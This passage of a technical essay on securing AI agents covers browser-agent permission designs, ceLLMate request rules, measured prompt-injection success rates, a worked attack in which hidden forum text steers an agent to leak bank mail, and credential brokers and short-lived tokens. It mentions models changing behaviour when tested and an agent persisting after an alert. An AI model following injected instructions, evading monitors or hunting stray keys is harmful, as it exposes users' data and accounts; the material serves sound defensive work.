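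For tasks that need an account, the user can grant permission for one site at a time. This limits what a misled agent can do, but permission for a webmail site usually covers reading, sending and deleting mail. Standing permissions also remain in force after the task they were granted for is finished. To address this, Google uses a separate check in Gemini that can require the user to confirm a high-impact action even if they have chosen "Always allow".

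### Chrome's agent: where it may read and where it may act

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for agents that work in the user's own browser. For each session, Chrome is meant to keep one list of origins the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. The planner, the Gemini model that chooses the next action, proposes the origins, and a separate gating function approves those relevant to the task. The gating function never sees web content, so text hidden in a page cannot reach it directly.

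Chrome enforces part of this by not sending the model any frame from an unlisted origin. This would defeat the frame attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, since the agent can't summarise text it never received. The agent can still carry data from any site it may read to any site where it may act, so the lists limit a leak to the sites involved in the task but don't prevent it.

Before Chrome opens a new origin for the planner, another model checks whether the site is relevant. Chrome applies the same check when a page tries to send the browser elsewhere. A web address can carry stolen text, so a fixed rule lets Chrome open an address written by a model only if it is already known and public.

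Another Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews every action the planner proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no raw web content. After a veto, the planner tries another approach, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures. The critic is best suited to catching actions unrelated to the task, such as opening a mailbox during a search for T-shirts. It would be worse at catching the effects of an injected review that steers the agent to a dishonest seller, because the user did ask to buy a T-shirt.

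The first release was simpler than this design. According to Parker, it tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks. Within two months of his post, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini still met the conditions for their attack, which suggests that the separation of frames was incomplete at the time.

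In June 2026, Google published Chrome guidance on WebMCP, which lets websites offer agents named functions in place of buttons. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports that even a trusted site's function can return a stranger's comment containing hidden instructions. Google concludes that it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". Being on the list of readable origins therefore doesn't make a site's text trustworthy.

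Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company now tests auto browse, Chrome's browsing agent, on thousands of simulated websites. The agent's browser runs in a gVisor sandbox. When the browser requests a real address such as YouTube's, a local proxy returns an imitation of the site, so that the model is less likely to detect the test and change its behaviour. Google's engineers can place prompt injections at any point in a task, in visible text, images, screen-reader labels or the results of WebMCP functions.

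### Rules on requests instead of clicks

Chrome's lists apply to whole sites. Finer rules are hard to express in terms of mouse clicks, because the same point on the screen may hold a photo on one page and a Delete button on the next. Blocking particular tools doesn't work well either. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

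The ceLLMate system checks the HTTP request that follows an agent's click. Browsers use HTTP requests to fetch pages and submit changes, so a click that places an order almost always produces one. The prototype is a Chrome extension that intercepts each request and allows or blocks it.

Its rules have two parts. An agent sitemap, which the website's developers would ideally write, matches requests to named actions. Policies then allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition. Suppose a user asks the agent to view their Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50. The rules would look roughly like this:

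| Action in the sitemap | Request that performs it | Decision for this task |
|---|---|---|
| `ViewCart` | GET, to the cart page | allow |
| `UpdateCart` | POST, to the cart address | refuse, because the task doesn't need it |
| `PlaceOrder` | POST, to the order address at checkout | allow if the total is at most $50 |

To enforce the last rule, ceLLMate has to know the total, which the order request does not contain. The sitemap specifies where the total appears on the checkout page, and the extension reads it from there. An agent might change a quantity and check out before the page shows the new price, so a small proxy slows down rapid changes. An agent could also get around the rule by buying two carts at $49 each. ceLLMate can prevent this by counting the orders and allowing only one.

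A language model selects the policies at the start of a task. Its only inputs are the user's request and the policy descriptions, so web pages cannot influence the selection. The user then confirms or edits the selection, which stays fixed until the user changes it. Requests to sites unrelated to the task fail by default.

### How ceLLMate performed

Meng and colleagues tested the selection step on 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks with three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). In each category, each model picked exactly the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks. Filling in limits such as a maximum price was harder. On the 32 shopping tasks that required it, each model got both the policies and the values right between 26 and 31 times. Some mistakes would only make a task fail, but others gave the agent more access than it needed, and the user would have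 to notice those in the confirmation window.

The blocking test used GitLab, a code-hosting site, with a sitemap covering 51 of its functions. The agent had permission to read and write issues, which was enough for its two tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. Injections from the WASP benchmark rarely worked on current models, so the researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken full control of the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12 of the scripts they wrote, which directly attempted WASP's attacker goals, such as deleting a project, creating an access token or registering the attacker's SSH key.

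This is better evidence than a test with particular injections, because the result doesn't depend on whether a model resists them. But each of the 12 attacks needed an action that the policy refused. A hijacked agent could still have written any text in the comment it was allowed to post. The test also covered only one website.

ceLLMate slowed browsing only slightly. Eleven page navigations on GitLab took an average of 13.93 seconds without it and 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries, an increase of 7.25%. With 300 entries they took 16.02 seconds, 15% longer than without ceLLMate. The extension used about 25 MB of memory. A user would hardly notice any of this, since the agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model.

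ceLLMate doesn't check WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. It adds no protection where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong. The prototype assumes that no malicious extension is interfering with requests. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that such extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. A dedicated browser profile with no other extensions would satisfy this assumption.

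### Downloads, the clipboard and local files

Rules about websites don't protect the computer the browser runs on. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent cannot open local files, change browser settings or use developer tools, and suggest that companies enforce these restrictions through Chrome's administrator policies.

An agent can upload files from the disk to a website through a form, so its browser should have access only to a folder of files that the user chose for the task. Downloads should go into a separate folder where nothing opens automatically, since the sandbox can't protect a user who opens a downloaded file outside the sandbox.

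The agent should have its own clipboard. If it shares the user's, the clipboard may hold a password that the user copied a minute earlier, and a malicious page could place a command there for the user to paste into a terminal later. A separate clipboard won't stop the agent from carrying text between sites, because the model can retype what it has read.

A flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel shows why it matters which machine a browser agent runs on. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* reports that an extension with only basic permissions could run its own code in the panel. The panel had privileged access to the camera, the microphone and local files, so the extension gained it too. Google fixed the flaw in early January 2026. An attacker would have gained much less from the flaw in a virtual machine with no camera or personal files.

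### Confirmation before payments and messages

Some actions are serious enough to need the user's approval even on a permitted site. Chrome asks before the agent signs in with a saved password or opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals. It also asks before purchases, payments and messages. The check against the fixed list is the most predictable because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause".

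The cloud version of Gemini uses a separate program to decide when to check with the user. Just before an action that would change something on a website, that program compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the action.

People approve most confirmation prompts they see, so a browser should ask for confirmation only before the few actions that are hard to undo. The prompt should show the recipient, the amount or the full text of the message, copied from the request the browser is about to send. If the agent writes the description instead, a hijacked agent can describe a theft as routine.

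### How often prompt injection succeeds

The newest detailed measurements come from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, a collection of attacked web pages built mostly from injections found on real sites. They tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks. At first they used each injection exactly as they had found it. If it failed, other models studied the agent's behaviour and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attacker succeeded:

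| Model | Original injection | After rewriting | Rewritten, to alter the answer | Rewritten, to change something on a site or in an app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
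| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

A test with fixed injections would have made all seven models look fairly safe and would have ranked Kimi K2 above Sonnet 5. The last two columns matter for sandbox design because browser limits can stop an agent from sending a message or changing an account, but not from giving the user a false answer. The false answer was the easier goal for attackers against every model.

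These rates probably overstate the danger to users of finished products, which add their own filters and confirmations. The attackers also received detailed feedback after each failed attempt, although a real attacker could practise on the same public models. The researchers work at Perplexity, which sells a browser that competes with several of the companies tested. The adaptive test did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

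Anthropic reports much lower attack success rates for its recent models. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

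The companies' figures may differ partly because they count successes differently. In late 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 8.0% of individual attacks worked against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% worked with improved safeguards. Chen and colleagues instead count a task as compromised if any attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance on each would give an attacker about a 59% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure would probably be lower, but a persistent attacker's chance of succeeding at least once can still be much higher than the rate per attempt.

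Other work from 2026 also suggests that persistence helps attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition in which sustained attacks continued to succeed against even the more robust models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that frontier models still follow injections when a group of cooperating agents searches for the right wording.

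Detectors help, but they make mistakes. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for injections, it wrongly flagged about 14–15% of clean pages. Their own small detector wrongly flagged 1.4–7.4%, depending on the page format. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector would raise one false alarm on average for every 20 clean pages an agent reads. Models can also follow injections that they are able to recognise. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked separately.

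### A forum page and an open mailbox

Suppose a user has their webmail open in one tab and asks the agent to summarise a thread on a home-repair forum. One reply contains hidden text that tells the agent to find the latest message from the user's bank and pass it on. The attacker has several ways to receive it:

| Step | What stops it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the hidden text | nothing reliable, though a detector may flag the page | the agent may start to follow the attacker |
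| It opens the mailbox | an empty profile, or a list of readable sites without the mail site | the bank's message reaches the model |
| It opens the attacker's site with the message in the address | the site lists, or Chrome's rule on composed addresses | the attacker finds the message in the server's log |
| It posts the message in the thread | a forum that the agent may only read, or a request rule that refuses new posts | anyone can read the message |
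| It emails the message to the attacker | a mail site where the agent may not act, or a confirmation prompt | the message arrives from the user's own account |

Keeping the agent out of the mailbox is the most valuable of these, because the later steps then have nothing to send. The others matter if that rule fails. With the single list in Chrome's first release, the agent could presumably have acted on the forum, so only the critic and a confirmation prompt could have stopped the post.

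The case becomes harder if the user asks the agent to answer a question in the thread with their boiler's model number, which is on a receipt in their mail. The agent now needs to both read the mailbox and post on the forum, so the site lists no longer separate the two. A confirmation prompt showing the exact text of the post would help, but it would be safer to have one agent find the receipt and pass only the model number, in a fixed format, to a second agent that can post but has never had access to the mailbox.

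### Can a limited browser still run errands?

ceLLMate would refuse a request to buy a coffee maker if the request named no website, even though the user may want the agent to choose the shop. The University of Washington says there is currently no clear way to fix the problems Roesner and Kohlbrenner found while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser they tested and also the most limited. People will use a different browser if a safe one can't do what they bought an agent for.

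The set of sites an agent may use can grow during a task. In Chrome's design, the planner can propose a new shop halfway through, and the gating function can approve it without interrupting the user. But a model decides which sites are relevant, so an attacker may be able to make a malicious shop look relevant to someone buying a coffee maker.

Splitting the errand into two sessions protects the user better. A logged-out agent could compare coffee makers on any site and return a short list. The user would pick one, and a second session, with access only to the shop selling it, could place one order of up to $200. A fake review could still lead to a poor choice, but it couldn't make the agent open the user's mail or spend more than the limit. The user has to step in once, which seems reasonable before a purchase.

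Rules as detailed as a spending limit require someone to write a sitemap for each shop. Meng and colleagues argue that websites will be slow to build special interfaces for agents, given that it took about two decades for most of them to adopt encrypted connections. Websites could be just as slow to provide sitemaps. The researchers suggest that trusted outsiders could write them, much as volunteers maintain the lists that ad blockers use. A company could start sooner, because its staff may need agents on only a handful of sites.

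Sorting an inbox is a harder task because private data and text from strangers arrive in the same place, and no list of sites can separate them. Request rules can still let the agent read messages, label them and save draft replies, while the browser blocks any request to send, forward or delete a message. The user would then read each draft and press Send.

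## Short-lived, narrow credentials kept outside the sandbox

An agent that only drafts replies doesn't need permission to send mail, but most jobs need some access to an account. Coding agents usually get this access through a token, a string that lets whoever presents it use a service. If the agent can read the token, so can a malicious install script, and either can copy it to another machine. The damage then depends on how long the token works and on its scope, meaning the resources and actions it permits. A developer can also keep the token outside the sandbox and have a program there add it to approved requests.

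### One token from issue to expiry

In the example job, the fix has to reach GitHub as a pull request. Suppose the team registers a GitHub App, which is a GitHub identity for software rather than a person, and installs it on the team's repositories. GitHub stores the app's public key, and the team keeps the matching private key with the controller, outside the sandbox.

When the job needs access, the controller proves the app's identity by signing a short statement with the private key. The statement contains the app's ID and an expiry time no more than ten minutes away. GitHub checks the signature and returns an installation access token, which expires after one hour.

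The controller can narrow the token in the same request, using one field to list up to 500 repositories the token may reach and another to list its permissions. The example job needs write access to one repository's contents and pull requests. GitHub never grants more than the app already has. But if the controller leaves both fields out, the token covers every repository in the installation and has all the app's permissions. This is the reverse of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because a forgotten field widens access without causing an error. GitHub's response lists the token's permissions, so the controller can compare them with what it requested and stop the job if they differ.

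Git can use the token as a password. The clone command GitHub gives puts the token in the repository's address, which Git saves in `.git/config`. A copy of the token then stays in the project folder, where any later command can read it. A safer approach is for the controller to clone the repository and pass the files into the sandbox without the token. GitHub stops accepting the token after an hour, even if nobody remembers to revoke it.

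Permission to write a repository's contents covers all its branches, so restricting the agent to one branch takes a separate rule on the repository. The controller can also use a read-only token while untrusted code is running and switch to a write token after the sandbox has closed. Similarly, Ghosh's example workflow for Tracekit Box splits the work into three jobs, and the job with the write token runs no code from the repository.

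### Current lifetimes

The table compares that token with three others that coding agents often use. GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running automated jobs, and AWS is Amazon's cloud.

| Credential | How long it works | What sets its scope |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub App installation token | one hour | the repositories and permissions in the request |
| GitHub Actions job token | until the job ends, or 24 hours at most | the permissions in the workflow file, for one repository |
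| AWS temporary role credentials | one hour by default, with a range from 15 minutes to 12 hours | the role's policy, which the request can narrow further |
| GitHub fine-grained personal access token | until a date the user chooses | the repositories and permissions the user selects |

The Actions and AWS figures are long-standing. AWS returns an exact expiry time with each set of credentials, and a controller should use that time instead of an assumed default.

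The personal access token is the easiest to set up, since it needs no app and no controller. In *Sandboxing coding agents* (August 2026), Lee describes giving one to a coding agent in Docker Sandboxes. His token has an expiry date and gives the agent write access to code, issues and pull requests in a single repository, and read access to test results. Lee has never had to give an agent more access than this. He warns against Docker's suggested command for storing the token, because it makes the token available to every sandbox. Another option stores it for a named sandbox only.

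GitHub began changing the format of its installation tokens in April 2026. The new tokens are no longer exactly 40 characters long, so a leak filter that searches for strings of that length would miss them.

AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for scientific computing services, reports that users, operators and security experts disagree about the ideal lifetime. It advises considering how well protected the token is, how much harm its loss would cause and which other safeguards exist. Similarly, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets a baseline lifetime that can vary with a service's ability to detect and revoke a compromised token. The final version came out on 15 September 2026, according to NIST's *News & Updates*.

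### What a short life buys

Detection matters because it can end an attack before the stolen token expires. Suppose a token is valid for a time L, an attacker steals it at a random moment in that period, and somebody stops the attacker a time T after the theft. The attacker can use the token for a time T or until it expires, whichever comes first.

If T is at least as long as L, the token always expires first. A token stolen at a random moment has half its life left on average, so the mean usable time is L/2.

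If T is shorter than L, there are two cases to average. In a fraction T/L of thefts, the token has less than T left to run, and the attacker gets T/2 on average. In all the others, the attacker gets the full T. The mean is therefore:

(T/L) × (T/2) + (1 − T/L) × T = T − T²/(2L)

T could be 2.5 hours, about as long as OpenAI's model kept running on 20 September after a reviewer picked up the alert. The table also covers a much faster response and a theft that nobody notices.

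| Token's life | Attacker stopped after 10 minutes | Attacker stopped after 2.5 hours | Theft never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 9.2 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 12 hours | 9.9 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes | 6 hours |
| 90 days | 10 minutes | 2.5 hours | 45 days |

A short credential lifetime matters most when nobody notices a theft, because a one-hour token then gives the attacker an average of 30 minutes instead of 45 days. It makes little difference when somebody reacts within ten minutes. Unnoticed thefts are probably common, since copying a key leaves no visible damage, as Lampson pointed out about leaks in general.

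Assuming that a token is stolen at a random moment understates the risk. Agents often install packages near the start of a job, so a malicious install script may find a token that is only a minute old, which gives the attacker almost the whole hour to use it. The controller can reduce this risk by requesting the token only when the job is ready to use it.

A token can also remain valid after its job ends. If the example job takes ten minutes, a token issued at the start works for another 50 minutes with no legitimate use. The controller should revoke the installation token as soon as the pull request is open, which takes one request to GitHub's API.

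### Why scope matters as much

Thirty minutes is enough time for an automated attack. A script can copy a one-gigabyte repository in about 80 seconds over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. GitHub usually allows an app at least 5,000 API requests an hour, and deleting a branch takes one request. Reducing the token's life from an hour to 15 minutes would therefore interrupt very few of these attacks.

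A narrower scope limits the loss however fast the attacker works. By default, a stolen GitHub App token exposes every repository on which the team installed the app. If the token is limited to one repository and two permissions, the attacker can copy that repository's code and damage its branches, but can't use it on any other repository.

Permission to create new credentials deserves special care because those credentials can outlast the token used to create them. For example, a token that can administer a repository can add a deploy key, which is an SSH key for that one repository. An attacker who steals the token can add a deploy key and keep using it after the token expires, until someone checks the list of keys and removes it.

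Other credentials in the sandbox can also make a narrow scope pointless. An old password in a settings file, for example, may give wider access than the token the developer limited. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, a privacy company's commentary on a NIST post, warns that an agent with a tight role will still look for an orphaned key on the machine. This fits the persistence OpenAI saw in its own models.

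Before a job starts, Tracekit Box copies the project into the micro-VM without credential files such as `.env` and SSH keys. It also won't start if a file, command line or environment variable contains the value of a registered secret. This check misses passwords that nobody registered.

### Renewal secrets

The figures in the table assume that the attacker gets only the token. If the sandbox also holds the private key that signs requests for new tokens, a script can copy the key and request another token every hour. GitHub's app keys don't expire, so the attacker's usable time is T however short the tokens are, and it has no limit if nobody notices the theft.

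It is easy to put a GitHub App's private key in the sandbox by mistake. GitHub's own libraries request an installation token and replace it whenever it expires, which is convenient in a controller. In the sandbox, a library can do this only if the private key is there too, and then the token's one-hour limit no longer protects anything.

Some secrets that can be used to get new credentials don't look like keys. Many web logins stay signed in with a refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens for weeks or months. Cloud metadata services, which the egress proxy blocks, also supply new credentials. If a GitHub Actions job has permission to request identity tokens, any program in the job can request them using the job's environment variables, so the agent should run in a separate job without that permission.

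Sometimes a sandbox has to contain a key. When developers host the environments that OpenAI's agents work in, the program inside needs a key to connect to OpenAI, and code written by the agent can read it. OpenAI therefore provides a key that can only connect environments, and its guidance is to keep the key used to start sessions and pay for model use outside the sandbox. A thief could presumably still use the restricted key to connect their own machine, so it also needs to be replaced from time to time.

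### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

GitHub has its own way of issuing narrow tokens, but a company with dozens of internal services needs a method that works for all of them. OAuth, the standard that most web services use to grant limited access, has an extension for this called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693.

To use it, the controller sends two tokens to the company's authorization server, which controls access. The subject token represents the developer whose access the agent will borrow, and the actor token identifies the agent's job. The request also names the service and scope the job needs. The server checks both tokens, applies the company's rules and returns a new token with its own expiry time.

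The new token identifies the developer and can also name the job in an `act` field, so the receiving service can detect that an agent was working for a person. RFC 8693 calls this delegation. It also permits impersonation, in which the token omits the field and identifies only the developer. Impersonation works with older services that don't support the field, but it makes the agent's actions look like the developer's own.

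RFC 8693 defines the token exchange messages, but each company sets its own policy. A badly configured server can return a token as broad as the one it received. The developer's original token remains valid after the exchange, so the exchange must happen outside the sandbox.

The job still needs some way to prove its identity, preferably without another stored password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists a framework called SPIFFE as one option. SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, examines a running program before giving it an identity. It can check, for example, which machine and container the program is in. Similarly, GitHub signs a statement that names a GitHub Actions job's repository and branch, and AWS can exchange the statement for temporary credentials.

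These methods identify where code runs but don't establish whether it is malicious. A malicious script in the same container as the controller could therefore obtain the same identity, which is another reason to run the controller elsewhere.

### Tokens tied to a key

Most tokens are bearer tokens, meaning a service accepts them from anyone who has the string. RFC 9449, from 2023, describes "demonstrating proof of possession" (DPoP), a way to tie a token to a key.

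The client, the program that will use the token, generates a public and a private key and signs its token request with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The client then sends a new proof with every request. The proof is a signed statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the fingerprint.

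A thief who has only the token can't produce these proofs. Copying an old proof helps little, since it works for only one method and one address and soon becomes too old to be accepted. A service that remembers the proofs' identifiers can also reject a repeated proof. But the proof doesn't cover the request body, so it can't reveal changes made to the content on the way.

How much DPoP helps depends on where the private key is. If the key is a file in the sandbox, a script can copy it along with the token. If programs in the sandbox can request signatures but can't copy the key, an attacker has to keep working from inside the sandbox. If the controller has the key, the sandbox needs neither the key nor the token, and DPoP mainly protects against copies of the token that leak from elsewhere, such as a server's log. GitHub's installation tokens are bearer tokens, so the example job can't use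 DPoP and relies on a short lifetime, a narrow scope and keeping the token outside the sandbox.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds the real secret and adds it to approved requests. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that it is odd for a developer to have to hide a key from the program that is supposed to use it. An agent needs a key for its model provider, for example, but a hijacked agent might send that key to a stranger. They cite a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. The attack tried to steal such keys.

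In Tracekit Box, the broker is part of the egress proxy. Suppose the developer starts a session and assigns it a GitHub token for `api.github.com`. The request then goes through these steps:

1. Inside the micro-VM, the variable that would normally contain the token holds a placeholder, which is `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 random-looking characters.
2. The agent's tool puts the placeholder in the Authorization header, the part of a web request that carries credentials.
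3. The proxy checks the connection, decrypts the request and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
4. It encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, after verifying GitHub's certificate.
5. When the response arrives, the proxy searches it for the token and blanks out any copy before passing it on.

The developer has to give exact host names because the broker accepts no wildcards. The broker also adds the secret to only one header. If a script puts the placeholder anywhere else in traffic that the proxy reads, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. A thief can't use the placeholder, but finding it in the wrong place is a good sign that something in the sandbox is trying to steal the token.

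Step 5 is needed because some services repeat parts of a request in their replies, particularly in error messages and test pages. A script could call such a page on purpose and read the real token in the reply. The proxy therefore searches replies for the token in its plain form and in several common encodings. A token returned in an unusual form, such as backwards, would get past the filter.

Ghosh tested the main cases with a server that stood in for an outside service. The server received the real value in the Authorization header, while programs in the micro-VM saw only the placeholder. When a script moved the placeholder to a header called `X-Smuggle`, the proxy refused the request.

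A broker holds many secrets in one program, so a bug in it can do serious damage. Ghosh's most serious finding from fuzzing was in this part of Tracekit Box. Inside a connection to an approved host, a script could write a request with another site's full address. Go's standard web library treated that form as naming no host, so the request passed the check and the proxy added the real token. A server that forwards requests by their full address could then have passed the token to the other site. Ghosh fixed this bug and another that let some unusual responses through without being searched for secrets.

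Replacing text in a header works only for some credentials. Git encodes the user name and password together before sending them, so a broker has to decode the header, replace the placeholder and encode the result again. AWS credentials are harder because the client signs each request with the secret and never sends it. The broker has to create the signature itself. SSH doesn't use HTTP headers, so it needs a different kind of broker.

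### Three versions of the broker

Terok's credential vault and the broker in OpenAI's guidance follow the same principle as Tracekit Box, with different amounts of detail.

| | Tracekit Box | Terok | OpenAI's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable in the sandbox | a placeholder | no real secrets | a key that can only connect environments |
| Destinations for the secret | exact hosts, in one header | outside servers, through a proxy | destinations the developer approves |
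| Storage outside | never in a file | encrypted, with help from a security chip if there is one | a secrets manager |
| Who builds the broker | included | included | the developer |
| Published evidence | scripted tests and fuzzing | a description of the design | instructions only |

Vyskočil and colleagues use the computer's trusted platform module, a chip that protects encryption keys, to store Terok's secrets. This helps if someone steals the disk, but much less if a malicious program is running on the host, because that program may be able to retrieve secrets from the vault.

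Terok's local stand-in for GitHub also means that the container needs no GitHub login. For each project, Terok creates a separate SSH key that the user registers with GitHub and that stays outside the container. Users set the model provider's key only once, however, and all later projects and tasks share it. If it leaks, the user has to replace it everywhere at once.

OpenAI describes a pattern for developers to build and warns that a secrets manager (a protected store for passwords and keys) doesn't help if the developer then copies the secret into the sandbox. Code written by the agent can read that copy as easily as a password in a text file.

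Tracekit Box has by far the most supporting evidence of the three, though all of it comes from Ghosh's own tests. A team that only wants to keep its GitHub login away from an agent may do better with Terok's approach, because the broker can't add a credential to the wrong request if the sandbox never uses that credential.

### What the agent can still do

A broker prevents theft of the secret but not its misuse. Suppose hidden instructions in the migration guide tell the agent to delete a colleague's branch, and the agent sends the request to `api.github.com` with the placeholder in the right header. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token, as it would for a legitimate request, and GitHub deletes the branch.

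Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program acts for a caller using authority the caller lacks. The remedy is to limit the requests with a narrower token or with the path and method rules that some egress proxies enforce. For the example job, the proxy could allow the request that opens a pull request and refuse any request that deletes something.

SSH has the same limit. An SSH agent, which has nothing to do with AI, is a small program that holds a user's keys and signs things on request without revealing the keys. Docker Sandboxes can connect a sandbox to the SSH agent on the user's computer so that a coding agent can sign its commits. Lee won't connect his usual SSH agent, because code in the sandbox could use his keys to log in wherever he can, even though it couldn't copy them. Instead, he starts a second SSH agent that holds one key, which he has registered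 with GitHub for signatures only. A hijacked coding agent could use that key to sign bad commits, but not to open any of his other repositories.

A broker doesn't stop misuse, but it is still worth having because the attacker has to work through the sandbox, under its network rules and within its time limit. With a stolen token, they could work from their own machine, where none of those controls would apply.

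### Jobs that outlast or outgrow their token

Some jobs take longer than an hour. The simplest solution is to request a longer-lived token, but the exposure table shows that an unnoticed thief could use a 12-hour token for six hours on average, compared with half an hour for a one-hour token.

With a broker, the controller can renew the token outside the sandbox. It requests a new token a few minutes before the old one expires and gives it to the broker. The agent keeps using the same placeholder and keeps its access for the whole job, but any leaked token still expires within the hour.

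The controller should run a few checks before renewing a token, or the short-lived token becomes permanent in practice. It can confirm that the job is still running and within its total time limit, and that no security alert is open. If it can't reach GitHub or the monitoring system, it should let the token expire. The agent may lose some time, though it can usually keep editing and testing without GitHub. Tracekit Box stops a session after an hour by default, so a GitHub token issued at the start would cover nearly all of it.

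A job may also need more access than anyone expected. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when its actions are "not fully predictable". For example, the agent may find that the failing test depends on a second private repository. Granting access to all repositories in advance would avoid interrupting the job, but the credential would no longer be narrow.

It would be better for the agent to request access to the second repository, and for the controller to issue a separate read-only token after a person agrees. As with a browser's confirmation prompts, the details that person sees should come from the controller's request, not the agent's description. Captain Compliance describes a reader comment that permission that was reasonable when a task began may not be reasonable after the agent has switched to other tools. The controller can check this again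 each time it renews a token.

### A separate identity for the agent

Many people avoid all this work by letting the agent use their own login. In an August 2026 post, NIST finds this common but calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts." The main objection is accountability. If the agent and the developer use the same account, a service can't distinguish which of them deleted a branch, and nobody can block the agent without also blocking the developer.

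Giving a coding agent its own name and keys takes little work. Lee's commits carry either his name or his name followed by "(agent)", and the agent signs with its own key, so anyone reading the project's history can see who wrote what. But he gives two sandboxes the same GitHub token and signing key. If the agent in one sandbox misbehaves, the signature won't show which one, and revoking the token stops both. With a separate token for each sandbox, he could revoke one without stopping the other, and the setup would take only a few minutes more.

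Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. A fixed identity makes it easier to review an agent's record and assign it an owner, while a separate identity for each task makes it easier to stop one job without affecting the others. There is a good case for doing both by giving the agent a permanent name and each job a temporary credential that refers to that name. Companies also need to delete unused identities. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM for this, a standard that many companies already use to create and remove employee accounts.

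The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments sent to NIST in a separate consultation on agent security. Several companies and industry groups, including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare, also called for agents to have unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation "at machine speed". The institute found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a sound basis but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies sell identity services and so have a commercial interest in every agent having an identity, but that doesn't undermine the argument about accountability.

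NIST hasn't finished a guide yet. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, now offers a summary of them on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). In mid-November the project was still collecting comments. Its first phase covers agents that companies run on their own systems, including agents that write and deploy software, but not agents from outside, such as a stranger's shopping agent on a company's website.

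Developers don't have to wait for the guide, because GitHub Apps, SPIFFE and token exchange can each already distinguish an agent from the person it works for. But there is no agreed way to combine them so that one company's service can recognise and limit an agent run by another.

### Revocation

Expiry limits the damage from token thefts that nobody notices. If the team detects a theft, it should revoke the token at once, but whether that takes effect immediately depends on how the service checks tokens. Some services look up each token in a database, so deleting the entry stops the token immediately. Others use self-contained tokens, which include their permissions and expiry time and are signed by the issuer. A service can verify these faster because it doesn't need a lookup, but it will accept a revoked token until it expires unless it also checks a list of revoked tokens.

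GitHub describes its new installation tokens as "stateless", which usually means self-contained. It gives performance as the reason for the change and doesn't discuss revocation. A team that relies on revoking these tokens should check that revocation works by revoking one and then trying to use it.

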